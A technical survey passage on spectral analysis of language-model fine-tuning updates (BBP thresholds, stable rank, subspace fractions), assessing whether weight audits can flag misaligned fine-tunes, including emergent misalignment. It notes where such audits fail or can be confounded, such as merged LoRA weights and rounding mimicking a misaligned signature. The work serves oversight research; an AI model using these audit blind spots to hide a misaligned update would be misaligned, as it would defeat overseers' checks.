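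Training adds structure to the orthogonal weights, mainly on the output side. A single training example changes these weights in proportion to $-\,\nu_t g_t^\top$, where $g_t$ is the orthogonal part of the input and entry $i$ of $\nu_t$ is the prediction error times neuron $i$'s output weight and slope. The error depends on the target and changes many neurons in a coordinated way. Over many examples, these changes add up to a few strong directions on the output side, while the input side remains a nearly random combination of the examples. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the largest eigenvalue of the orthogonal weights' Gram matrix reached 63, whereas the edge of the spectrum was at 4 before training.

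Whitening with $\Sigma$ cannot remove these outliers, because $\Sigma$ is already the identity. They depend on the objective through the prediction error, but their input directions contain no information about the target, so an auditor looking for inputs that trigger the trained behaviour would find unrelated directions. In principle, a second run from the same starting weights on fresh data could expose this, because the input direction of such an outlier should change while a real target direction should stay the same. When uneven inputs cause the false outliers, the input direction is stable and the output direction changes.

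Demir and Doğan also tested whether these changes help the network. In a smaller simulation, keeping the orthogonal directions fixed gave a lower test error than training them. This fits their argument that the outliers only add variance to the predictions. But fixing the directions also stopped the orthogonal weights from growing, so the improvement may not come from removing the outliers.

### Where the threshold does not bind

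*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a different kind of matrix. It flattens each training update of the whole model into one row and stacks about 10 consecutive updates, which gives a matrix with about 10 rows and 100 million columns. Xu argues that the BBP threshold is "vacuous" here because every singular value is far above it, and that the largest gap between consecutive singular values matters instead. That gap came after the second singular value in a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories and after the third in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

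The shape of the matrix makes detection easy. For noise of level $\sigma$ in a 10 × 160,000,000 matrix, all the noise singular values lie within about $3\sigma$ of $12{,}650\sigma$, and a planted direction of only $200\sigma$ can disturb this narrow band. But a singular value well above $200\sigma$ may contain no signal, because noise alone reaches $12{,}650\sigma$. The claim that all ten directions are signal therefore depends on Xu's estimate of the noise, which is very low. Adam moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.001 an update of 160 million weights can have a length of nearly 13. The smallest singular values Xu reports start at about 12. If much of each update is random, some of those directions could be noise.

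For a single layer's $\Delta W$, both dimensions are in the thousands, so the noise singular values spread over a wide band and the threshold matters again. Xu also expects the threshold to become relevant in a layer-by-layer analysis.

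## Does the rank of an update depend on the objective?

The inputs alone can produce one outlier in $\Delta W$, but the objective might still affect how many directions an update uses. Gupta's proposed test works only if misaligned fine-tunes are concentrated in fewer directions than harmless ones of equal energy. If they are, an auditor could tell the two apart by rank, without any examples of the model behaving badly.

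### Gupta's critical rank

Gupta extends the planted-direction model to a signal of rank $r$:

$$\Delta W = N + \sum_{i=1}^{r}\beta_i\, a_i b_i^\top .$$

The $a_i$ are mutually perpendicular and have length one, and so do the $b_i$. Direction $i$ has strength $\theta_i = \beta_i^2/(p\sigma^2)$ and stands out from the noise only if $\theta_i > \sqrt\gamma$, the BBP threshold. Holding the signal's energy fixed means holding the summed strength $\tau = \sum_i\theta_i$ fixed. If the signal spreads this sum equally, each direction has strength $\tau/r$, and the directions stand out when

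$$\frac{\tau}{r} > \sqrt\gamma, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad r < r^\ast = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt\gamma}.$$

In a 4096×4096 layer, $\tau = 16$ means the signal has 0.4 percent of the noise's energy, and $r^\ast$ is 16. If the signal were split equally among eight directions, each would have strength 2 and be distinguishable from the bulk, but with 32 directions, each would have strength 0.5 and would not be. For an 11008×4096 MLP matrix, $r^\ast$ rises to 26 because $\sqrt\gamma$ is smaller.

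The critical rank is proportional to the signal's energy. If the signal has 10 percent of the noise's energy, a harmless update in the square layer must spread equally over at least 410 directions to stay hidden. With the higher threshold that Forner and colleagues found for many simultaneous signals, the minimum would fall to a little over 200. An update that spreads unequally is easier to detect, because one strong direction makes it visible whatever its rank.

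For misaligning updates, Gupta cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely. A rank-one LoRA adapter is enough to cause this, so a concentrated update can misalign a model, but unrestricted training might still produce a diffuse update. Gupta calls the rank of harmless updates "the measurement on which the entire approach rests", but has no such measurement and leaves the hypothesis untested.

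The test requires two fine-tunes of all weights, one misaligned and one harmless, from the same base model and with the same recipe. Gupta also rescales the two updates to equal total energy before comparing them. But rescaling multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so it leaves $\tau$ unchanged. Two updates with equal total energy can still differ greatly in signal, and the one with more signal would have more visible directions even if both had the same rank.

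### Why rank measures disagree

An unrestricted update usually has full or nearly full rank in the strict sense, as *Sparsity May Be All You Need* found for two released models. Researchers therefore use softer measures of rank, and Altaf compares five. Let $e_i = s_i^2/\sum_j s_j^2$ be direction $i$'s share of the energy and $w_i = s_i/\sum_j s_j$ its share of the summed singular values. The table applies each measure to a spectrum with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1. It also gives Altaf's averages for an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B and for random noise, as percentages of the maximum rank.

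| Measure | Definition | Simple spectrum | SFT update | Noise | Gap to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of $s_i$ that are at least 1% of $s_1$ | 1,000 | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i w_i\log w_i)$ | 986 | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions with 90% of the energy | 891 | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i e_i^2$ | 110 | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% |
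| Stable rank | $1/e_1$ | 11 | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

All five measures would give 1,000 for a flat spectrum. In the simple spectrum, the strong direction has 9 percent of the energy, which makes the stable rank 11, but the threshold count includes it as only one of 1,000 directions. Real updates also have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that together hold most of the energy. So an update can be nearly full-rank by one measure and highly concentrated by another.

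Three of the measures are closely related to the family

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i e_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha=0$, $R_\alpha$ counts the nonzero directions, which the threshold count approximates. At $\alpha=2$ it is the participation ratio, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the stable rank. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the strong directions. For any matrix, $R_\alpha$ falls or stays the same as $\alpha$ rises, so a stable rank below the participation ratio is not evidence about the objective. Comparing an update with noise on the same measure is more useful.

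Noise doesn't have a flat spectrum either. Dividing its total energy by the square of its top singular value gives a stable rank of about

$$\frac{pq}{(\sqrt p+\sqrt q)^2},$$

which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix and about half for Qwen's MLP matrices. Altaf started with the threshold count, saw 97 percent against 99.6, and concluded that fine-tuning looks almost like noise. By stable rank, the same update is 4.5 times below noise.

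In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained all weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and measured the 90 percent energy rank of the updates. In one 4096×4096 query matrix, about half of the directions were needed to reach 90 percent of the update's energy. The figure for pure noise of that shape is 51 percent, so this measure barely distinguishes the update from noise. They also found that the rank grew with the amount of training data, although the objective stayed the same.

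### Instruction data against Wikipedia and code

Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. Each model had four runs, one each on 10,000 instruction examples (SFT), Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. All runs used the same optimiser settings and lasted three epochs. Every Qwen run used about 1.75 million training tokens per epoch, and every SmolLM2 run used about 1.9 million. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

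Altaf's first runs stored the weights in bf16, a common 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant bits of each weight. Rounding erased any small enough change, and 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed, so the measured update was an artefact of rounding. Altaf then repeated the runs with 32-bit weights and checked that no more than about one weight in 100,000 had stayed the same.

The table gives the stable ranks from the repeated runs as fractions of the maximum rank. It includes two DPO runs, which started from Qwen's SFT model.

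| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code update | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled-words update | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DPO update | 0.053 | – |
| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 0.055 | – |
| Pretrained weights | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Random noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen, the differences in stable rank between SFT, Wikipedia and code are no larger than the variation between layers would explain. On SmolLM2, the differences exceed the variation between repeated runs, since repeating a run with a new seed and data sample changed its stable rank by at most 0.0003. But SFT falls between Wikipedia and code there, so instruction training doesn't stand out in either model.

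The stable rank also depends on the amount of training. The longer code run, which had as many steps as SFT, raised it from 0.094 to 0.114 on Qwen and from 0.034 to 0.042 on SmolLM2. This agrees with Biderman and colleagues and with the linear model, where the weaker directions catch up as training continues.

Shuffled text, from which a model can learn very little, gave the most concentrated updates. A single direction had on average 9 percent of the energy on Qwen and 21 percent on SmolLM2. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly make frequent words more likely. In Qwen's late layers the top directions lined up with word frequency, but so did those of the SFT and code updates, so this does not explain the difference. Another possible explanation, which Altaf did not test, is that the concentration comes from the inputs. Qwen's training loss averaged 5.4 on shuffled text, against 2.2 on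 normal articles, and large errors with no consistent direction would leave noise shaped like the activation covariance.

But the inputs can't explain everything. Qwen's key and value matrices have the same shape and receive exactly the same vectors, yet their SFT updates have stable ranks of 0.064 and 0.251. That fourfold difference must come through the upstream gradients. The Wikipedia and code runs show nearly the same gap, so it is not evidence of instruction training.

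### DPO with half the labels swapped

The four kinds of text differ in their inputs as well as their objectives, so DPO allows a cleaner test. Altaf trained Qwen's SFT model on 10,000 preference pairs and compared it with the matched control, which has half its pairs swapped. On about 190 held-out pairs, the real run favoured the preferred reply 65 percent of the time and the control 51 percent, about chance. A second real run, with a new seed and data sample, reached 74 percent.

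The two updates had the same total size and were almost equally concentrated, with stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055. The difference of 0.002 is larger than the 0.001 between the two real runs, but only about 1/200 of the gap between these updates and noise. So nearly all of the concentration appeared even without a consistent preference to learn.

However, the preference signal was weak. The real run's mean training loss was 0.69, about the same as the DPO loss of a model with no preference between the replies ($\log 2 \approx 0.693$). Stronger preference training might change the spectrum more, and Altaf ran only one control on one model.

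*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that updates had a few strong directions and a residual tail in 12 settings, which included DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Zhang and colleagues conclude from experiments with corrupted supervision that a coherent match between prompts and preferences helps determine whether this structure can form. But Altaf's control suggests that an update can be concentrated without a consistent preference. The results may not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which limit the update to a few directions, while Altaf trained the full matrices.

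Updates with the same stable rank can still point in different directions. For each matrix, Altaf took the 16 strongest left singular vectors of two updates, $U_A$ and $U_B$, and calculated

$$\frac{\lVert U_A^\top U_B\rVert_F^2}{16}.$$

This overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averaged about 0.04 between a Qwen update and random subspaces. Altaf also calculated a signed cosine, which treats each update as one long vector and so depends on the update's sign.

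| Updates compared | Training pairs in common | Subspace overlap | Signed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second real DPO runs | 16% | 0.28 | 0.084 |
| First real run and swapped control | 100% | 0.27 | 0.040 |
| Second real run and swapped control | 16% | – | 0.001 |

The signed cosine separates the real runs from the control, but the subspace overlap does not. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of the update, and the overlap does not depend on sign. The overlap also partly reflects directions that appear in fine-tuning updates for almost any data. On Qwen, the overlaps between SFT, Wikipedia and code updates are 0.20 to 0.22, but their signed cosines are at most 0.006.

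Altaf does not treat the signed cosine as a measure of preference learning alone, because the runs also share training pairs. The second real run shares 16 percent of its pairs with each of the other runs, so the fairest comparison is between its cosines with them, 0.084 and 0.001. Even this difference could come from memorised labels instead of a general preference. If each pair added its own unrelated piece to the update, a 16 percent overlap would give a cosine of 0.16, and swapping half the labels would cancel it. But two Wikipedia runs with only 1 percent of their training data in common had a cosine of 0.08, so runs can agree this much without many shared examples.

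### Released models and rounding

Altaf also measured thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. By threshold count, all thirteen updates had 91 to 99 percent of full rank. Their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The table shows seven of the pairs.

| Released update | Stable rank | Noise | Entries of $\Delta W$ that are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
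| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 0.280 | 0.434 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 0.051 | 0.432 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from the general base | 0.200 | 0.432 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 0.082 | 0.373 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 0.080 | 0.336 | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.012 | 0.336 | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.013 | 0.336 | 52% |

The two Qwen2.5 instruct models have similar purposes, but their stable ranks differ more than fivefold. The mathematics model's stable rank falls between theirs. These comparisons are uncontrolled, because the releases differ in data, recipe and amount of training.

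An exact zero in a weight difference means both checkpoints store the same bf16 value. Altaf simulated the rounding error and counted the directions in each update that were stronger than any that rounding could produce. Rounding was not a serious concern for ten of the thirteen pairs. But only 13 percent of the directions in OLMo's DPO update were stronger than rounding error, and only 3 percent in its reinforcement learning update. The very low stable ranks of these two updates come from a few real directions on top of rounding noise, and Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from those ranks.

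*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that updates from reinforcement learning are approximately low-rank, while updates from SFT and distillation (training on another model's outputs) are not. Rounding and update size both complicate this comparison. The SFT and distillation updates were 10 to 100 times larger, so the objective was not the only difference. In Altaf's runs, the DPO update was also about an eighth of the size of the SFT update and more concentrated, but the control with swapped labels was just as small and concentrated even though it had learned no preference. Whether an update counts as low-rank also depends on how rank is measured. OLMo's reinforcement learning update has 92 percent of full rank by threshold count.

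The mismatched OLMo base is just as hard to spot by stable rank, which is 0.077 for its difference from the SFT model and 0.080 for the real SFT update. The cosine similarity between the weights does reveal the mismatch. It was at least 0.99 for the base and instruct pairs and the true OLMo stages. But a low cosine doesn't prove that the base is wrong, since heavily retrained coding and mathematics models had cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their real bases.

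### How LoRA changes the spectrum

In LoRA the developer sets the maximum rank, so a LoRA update cannot test Gupta's hypothesis. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, show how the restriction works at the first gradient step. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix and $A_0$ is the random starting value of $A$, the first update is proportional to

$$-G\,A_0^\top A_0 .$$

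The factor $A_0^\top A_0$ confines the input side of the update to the subspace spanned by the $r$ random rows of $A_0$. Later steps change $A$, so this subspace can move.

Other settings also change the effective number of directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on a single task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The updates from full fine-tuning had entropy effective ranks above 400. LoRA with $r = 768$ can in principle produce any update to a 768×768 matrix, but its updates had much lower effective ranks, above 100 when the scaling constant $\alpha$ was twice $r$ and below 50 when $\alpha$ was 8. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, likewise report that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than the chosen $r$.

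LoRA also changes the strongest singular vectors of $W$ itself. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it has low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the pretrained matrix. They found intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of many LoRA models but almost never after full fine-tuning. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, the intruders disappeared at $r = 2048$.

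*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calculates how strong an update must be to create an intruder. It uses the same outlier equation as for planted directions, but with the pretrained weights in place of the noise. Measured by participation ratio, full fine-tuning spread its updates over about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest new direction in these updates typically had less than 1 percent of the strength needed for an intruder. The updates are diffuse compared with LoRA's but concentrated compared with noise, which has a participation ratio of about 2,048 in a 4096×4096 matrix.

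The learning rate can matter as much as the choice of method. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate in a LoRA fine-tune of Mistral-7B on mathematics, the share of matrices with intruder dimensions fell from 91 to 27 percent, and performance on the trained task did not get worse.

An auditor may not know that a developer used LoRA, because developers can add $BA$ to the base weights and release only the sum. If they store that sum in bf16, rounding adds weak noise in nearly every direction. Even if the training was harmless, the resulting $\Delta W$ has a few strong directions and many weak ones, which is the pattern Gupta expects of a misaligned fine-tune.

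### What remains of the hypothesis

Altaf's results provide part of the measurement that Gupta lacked. Each of the thirteen released updates had an average of between 22 and 243 singular values per matrix above the largest expected from Gaussian noise of the same size. A simple test for such outliers would therefore flag all thirteen models, even though they are ordinary.

This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Altaf tested no misaligned model. A misaligned update could be even more concentrated than a harmless one from the same recipe. An auditor would need a matched control to detect this, because ordinary releases range from 0.012 to 0.280, too widely for any fixed cut-off to work. The control would also have to match the data closely, because shuffling the words of harmless articles more than halved the stable rank. A low rank could therefore as easily indicate useless data as a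 harmful objective.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares misaligned fine-tunes with harmless and shuffled controls by the direction of their weight changes instead of the rank. It measures how closely each weight change follows the gradient of a misalignment score. This measure did not separate the misaligned fine-tunes from the harmless ones.

Even a perfect measurement of rank would miss most of what an update does. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that post-training barely changes the entropy effective rank of $W$ and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf re-examined this claim and found that the real post-training update in Qwen3-0.6B changed that rank by 0.13 percent. Random updates of the same size changed it by about 0.5 percent, but they reduced the base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,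 from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent.

One of those random updates had the same singular values as the real update but random singular vectors, so the two have the same rank by every measure. The model with this random update solved 5.8 percent of the problems, and the released instruct model solved 64.5 percent.

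## Which directions of an update change when the objective changes?

A random update with the same singular values as the real one ruined Qwen3-0.6B's arithmetic, so whatever post-training taught that model depends on the update's directions. An auditor therefore needs to know which of those directions would differ under another objective. Ruscio and Thompson, who provide the most detailed measurements, find that query and key updates favour the strongest input directions under every objective they tried. They have much less evidence about the output side.

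### Measuring where an update points

Their measure compares an update with a chosen subspace of the residual stream. Let $\Pi$ be the projector onto a subspace with $k$ of the stream's $d$ dimensions. It keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace and removes the rest. The relative subspace fraction (RSF) of an update is

$$\mathrm{RSF} = \frac{d}{k}\cdot\frac{\lVert \Delta W\,\Pi\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}\ \text{ for reads},\qquad \mathrm{RSF} = \frac{d}{k}\cdot\frac{\lVert \Pi\,\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}\ \text{ for writes.}$$

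In both cases the projector acts on the side that faces the stream. A randomly oriented update has an average RSF of 1, and multiplying an update by a constant leaves its RSF unchanged. Ruscio and Thompson use $k = 50$ and three subspaces:

- the input subspace, which contains the directions where a layer's inputs vary most (by default, when the base model processes Wikipedia text)
- the prediction subspace, which contains the directions that the unembedding amplifies most when it scores the vocabulary
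- the behaviour subspace, which contains the main differences between the final-layer activations of the aligned model and those of its base.

They applied the measure to 14 released updates from seven base models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The aligned models had been trained with SFT, DPO or ORPO, another preference-training method. The table gives the average RSF.

| Matrices | Input subspace | Prediction subspace | Behaviour subspace |
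|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key (reads) | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Value, gate and up (internal reads) | 1.36 | 1.06 | – |
| Attention output and MLP down (writes) | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

For reads, the input value exceeded the prediction value in all 14 updates, but the input value ranged from 1.22 to 3.14. The updates are not independent, since several share a base model and some DPO updates include the preceding SFT stage.

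An RSF of 2.08 means that only about 2.5 percent of the update's energy lies in the input subspace, compared with the 1.2 percent expected by chance for 50 directions out of 4,096. The RSF doesn't describe the other 97.5 percent, which lies outside that subspace.

The behaviour subspace should interest an auditor most, because it comes from what fine-tuning changed in the model. Updates were only slightly concentrated in it, but its directions come from the final layer, and earlier layers use the same coordinates only approximately.

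The effect of the calibration text supports the input explanation. For the SFT update of Mistral-7B, the read RSF was 2.22 when Ruscio and Thompson estimated the input subspace from Wikipedia articles and 3.26 when they used conversations with an assistant. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also had higher values with instruction data. Instruction data is closer to these models' fine-tuning data, so it should give a better estimate of the directions that were prominent in their training inputs.

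### Three training runs from one starting point

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the objective, so Ruscio and Thompson also trained Pythia-410M, a small open model. They began with 64 steps of SFT on preferred replies from a preference dataset. From the resulting model, they ran their three branches (Wikipedia text, SFT and DPO) for 128 steps each. They repeated the procedure with three seeds.

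| Branch | Reads, input | Reads, prediction | Writes, input | Writes, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 6.91 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 1.42 |
| SFT | 3.52 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| DPO | 3.74 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.42 |

Pythia's residual stream has only 1,024 dimensions, so these values correspond to larger shares of energy. The input subspace contains 34 percent of the read update's energy in the Wikipedia branch, 17 percent in the SFT branch and 18 percent in the DPO branch, compared with 5 percent expected by chance.

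The Wikipedia and SFT branches differ mainly in their text, and their read values differ by a factor of two. The SFT and DPO branches use different losses but the same prompts and preferred replies, and their read values differ by 6 percent. This suggests that the text affects the read value more than the loss does. But the input subspace came from the same corpus that the Wikipedia branch trained on, which would raise that branch's value even if nothing else differed.

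The DPO branch learned very little about preferences. Compared with the starting point, it increased the margin in favour of the preferred reply on only 46 to 55 percent of held-out pairs, about as often as chance. SFT, which never processed the dispreferred replies, increased it on 52 to 61 percent. The experiment shows that all three training runs favour the input subspace, but not that successful preference training would change the weights in the same directions as SFT.

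Ordinary pretraining produces the same pattern. Between steps 128,000 and 143,000 of Pythia's original pretraining, the read update's RSF in the input subspace averaged 3.30 and was above 1 in all 24 layers. The average was much higher for the query matrices (5.04) than for the key matrices (1.57). So an auditor who finds an update concentrated in the leading input directions can't infer that the developer did any alignment training.

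### Pairing gradients with the wrong tokens

The gradient of a layer is a sum of upstream gradients multiplied by inputs, $\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$. Its preference for the input subspace could come from the inputs alone, or from the particular way in which large errors coincide with certain inputs. Ruscio and Thompson separated these possibilities by shuffling. They kept all the upstream gradients and all the inputs of a batch, but paired each upstream gradient with the input of a randomly chosen token:

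$$B_\pi = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_{\pi(t)}^\top ,$$

where $\pi$ is a random permutation of the $N$ tokens. The error at "bridge" might now multiply the activation at "the", so a step along $B_\pi$ could teach the model almost nothing about which word to predict where.

A short calculation gives the input side of the shuffled gradient. Write $\bar\delta$ and $\bar x$ for the averages over tokens. Averaging over all permutations gives

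$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[B_\pi^\top B_\pi\right] = N^2\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2\,\bar x\bar x^\top + \frac{\sum_t\lVert\delta_t-\bar\delta\rVert^2}{N-1}\,\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(x_t-\bar x)^\top .$$

The two terms on the right-hand side come from the mean and covariance of the inputs. The objective affects only their relative weight, through the size of the average upstream gradient and the spread around that average. So if the real gradient has the same RSF as the shuffled one, its alignment with the input subspace does not require a special match between errors and tokens.

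The table gives the results for query and key matrices, averaged over three layers and four points in training. Its last three columns concern the optimiser.

| Branch | Raw gradient | Shuffled gradient | Adam's step | Update so far | Sum of clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| SFT | 7.6 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| DPO | 7.6 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 7.6 |

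Shuffling changed the RSF from 10.0 to 9.8 in the Wikipedia branch and from 7.6 to 7.9 in the other two branches. This is strong evidence that the inputs alone determine how much of a read gradient lies in the input subspace.

The control does not test whether the objective determines the output directions. The shuffled gradient is built from the same upstream gradients, so its columns lie in the same span as before, and the objective could still determine that span. Testing this would require replacing the upstream gradients, for instance by training on the same text with different labels.

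The result is limited even on the input side. RSF adds up the energy in 50 directions, so two gradients with the same total could favour different ones. The gradients also came from batches of only two sequences, or two preference pairs in the DPO branch. Over many training steps, a consistent signal grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random contributions grow with the square root of that number. The pairing of errors with tokens could therefore matter more in a long fine-tune than in a single gradient, but no one has shuffled it throughout a whole run.

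### How much the optimiser removes

Adam's steps had 40 to 60 percent less enrichment than the raw gradients. A plain sum of the clipped gradients, without Adam's rescaling, kept nearly all of the enrichment, so the reduction comes from the rescaling.

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) describes this as a smoothed version of sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each entry. Suppose every row of a gradient is a multiple of $(10, 1)$. Sign descent turns each row into $\pm(1, 1)$, which has only 60 percent of its energy along the original direction. If we first rotate the coordinate axes so that the rows become multiples of $(1, 0)$, sign descent preserves the direction completely. The amount of concentration that survives therefore depends on how the strong input directions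 align with the coordinate axes, which is unrelated to the objective.

Ruscio and Thompson also divide the input subspace's share of the energy by its share of the activation variance. A ratio of 1 means the subspace receives energy in proportion to its variance, as in the earlier model of incoherent errors shaped by the inputs. In the Wikipedia branch, the raw gradient had a ratio of 1.01 and Adam's step had a ratio of 0.64. In the SFT and DPO branches, the values were 0.71 and 0.31.

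The shortfall is much larger in released models. In six aligned checkpoints, measured at one layer about two-thirds of the way through each network, the top 50 directions had 43 to 61 percent of the activation variance but only 1.6 to 4.0 percent of the update's energy. That is 12 to 29 times less energy than they would have if energy were proportional to variance. In Mistral-7B's SFT update, they had 1.6 percent of the energy, barely above the 1.2 percent expected by chance.

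Ruscio and Thompson attribute this gap to Adam acting over much longer training, but they did not follow a long run to check. In the Pythia branches, Adam accounts for a factor of only about two. Another possible cause is that directions with less variance catch up as training continues, as the linear model predicts. The calibration text also differed from the real training text, so the measured subspace may have missed some of the directions that mattered. Whatever the cause, whitening such an update with the full covariance would probably overcorrect.

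### Why cancellation leaves the direction unchanged

Individual tokens' contributions to a gradient mostly cancel. Ruscio and Thompson measured this with coherence, the length of the contributions' sum divided by the sum of their individual lengths. Coherence was between 0.06 and 0.09 in all three branches, so more than 90 percent of the total length canceled.

Coherence this low can occur without severe conflict between tokens, because $N$ unrelated contributions of equal size would have a coherence of about $1/\sqrt N$. For the 512 tokens of a Wikipedia batch, this baseline is 0.044, and the measured value was 0.066. Contributions of unequal size would raise the baseline, so a single batch contains little agreement beyond chance.

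This is partly because attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so raising all of a query's scores equally has no effect. Each query's gradient therefore pushes some keys' scores up and others down, and another query's gradient may do the opposite.

Cancellation makes the gradient much shorter without turning it away from the strongest inputs. It would change the update's direction if it removed more from some directions than from others, but coherence was almost the same inside the input subspace as outside it (0.084 and 0.085 in the SFT branch, for example).

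### The output side

Ruscio and Thompson collected the upstream gradients token by token at the outputs of the write matrices. In OLMo-2-1B's SFT setting, these gradients were highly structured, with 50 of the 2,048 directions containing 55 to 59 percent of their variance. But those 50 directions overlapped with the prediction subspace barely more than chance (0.026 to 0.029, compared with 0.024), even though the gradients start at the unembedding.

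The overlap was much higher early in pretraining. In Pythia-410M, it rose to 0.242 at step 1,000, five times the chance level, and had fallen to 0.105 by the end. The write weights' own RSF in the prediction subspace followed the same pattern, rising from 1.00 at step 16 to 2.52 at step 1,000, then falling to 1.30. Fine-tuning begins long after this period, by which time the gradients mostly point in other directions. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that the stage of training matters more for this alignment than the objective does.

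Ruscio and Thompson's measurements do not show which directions of the update depend on the objective. All three branches had a write RSF of 1.42 in the prediction subspace, which is about 7 percent of the energy. The other 93 percent could point in entirely different directions in each branch. Ruscio and Thompson did not compare the leading output directions of the SFT and DPO branches with each other, though that comparison would be the most informative about the objective. Altaf's swapped-label test did compare output directions, and only the signed cosine distinguished the real runs from the control.

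A different objective can change the write side substantially. Ruscio and Thompson examined four models that others had fine-tuned with contrastive losses, which bring the vectors of matching texts together and push those of unrelated texts apart. Three had write values between 1.07 and 1.10 in the prediction subspace, like ordinary alignment updates. The fourth, E5-Mistral-7B, reached 1.71, well above the maximum of 1.21 among the 14 alignment updates. An SFT update of the same Mistral base scored 1.13. The 1.71 can't be attributed to the contrastive loss, because only one of the four models had such a high value and the models also differ in data and training recipe. But it does show that late training can favour the prediction subspace.

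A low RSF also doesn't mean that a subspace is unimportant, or that training had to use the matrices it did. In a separate experiment, Ruscio and Thompson restricted LoRA to one group of matrices at a time, with the same number of trainable parameters. Training only the query and key matrices achieved 83 percent of the loss reduction from training all groups together, and training only the write matrices achieved 98 percent. A developer could therefore teach much the same behaviour through either group, with very different changes to the weights.

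### Do updates inherit their directions from the pretrained weights?

An update's directions might also come from the pretrained matrix, if fine-tuning strengthens or adjusts directions that were already strong there. Ruscio and Thompson found some support for this. In the leading singular directions of their own base weights, OLMo 2's SFT updates had an RSF of 8.63 for reads and 4.22 for writes. In the activation subspace, the same updates scored 2.01 for reads and 0.89 to 0.98 for writes. Ruscio and Thompson use this contrast to argue that the activation pattern does not merely restate the structure of the weights. The contrast also shows that, in this model, the pretrained weights predict the update's directions better than the activations do.

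This need not be a separate mechanism, because pretrained weights affect both factors of the gradient. The attention score between query $i$ and key $j$ is $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the two vectors. The upstream gradient for the query is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_j \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s_{ij}}\,k_j .$$

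Ignoring position encodings, the gradient with respect to a query is a combination of keys, which the key matrix produces. The pretrained key matrix therefore shapes the output side of a query update under any objective.

In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on four tasks in a row and identified the singular directions of each weight matrix that were stronger than noise. Before training on a new task began, its inputs and upstream gradients already lay disproportionately along the directions inherited from earlier tasks, and the later weight changes were concentrated there too. Undoing the changes that involved directions outside the noise range damaged performance on the new task more than undoing changes along the same number of ordinary directions. Changes along inherited directions may therefore contain much of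 what the new task taught, so an auditor should not discard them as an artefact.

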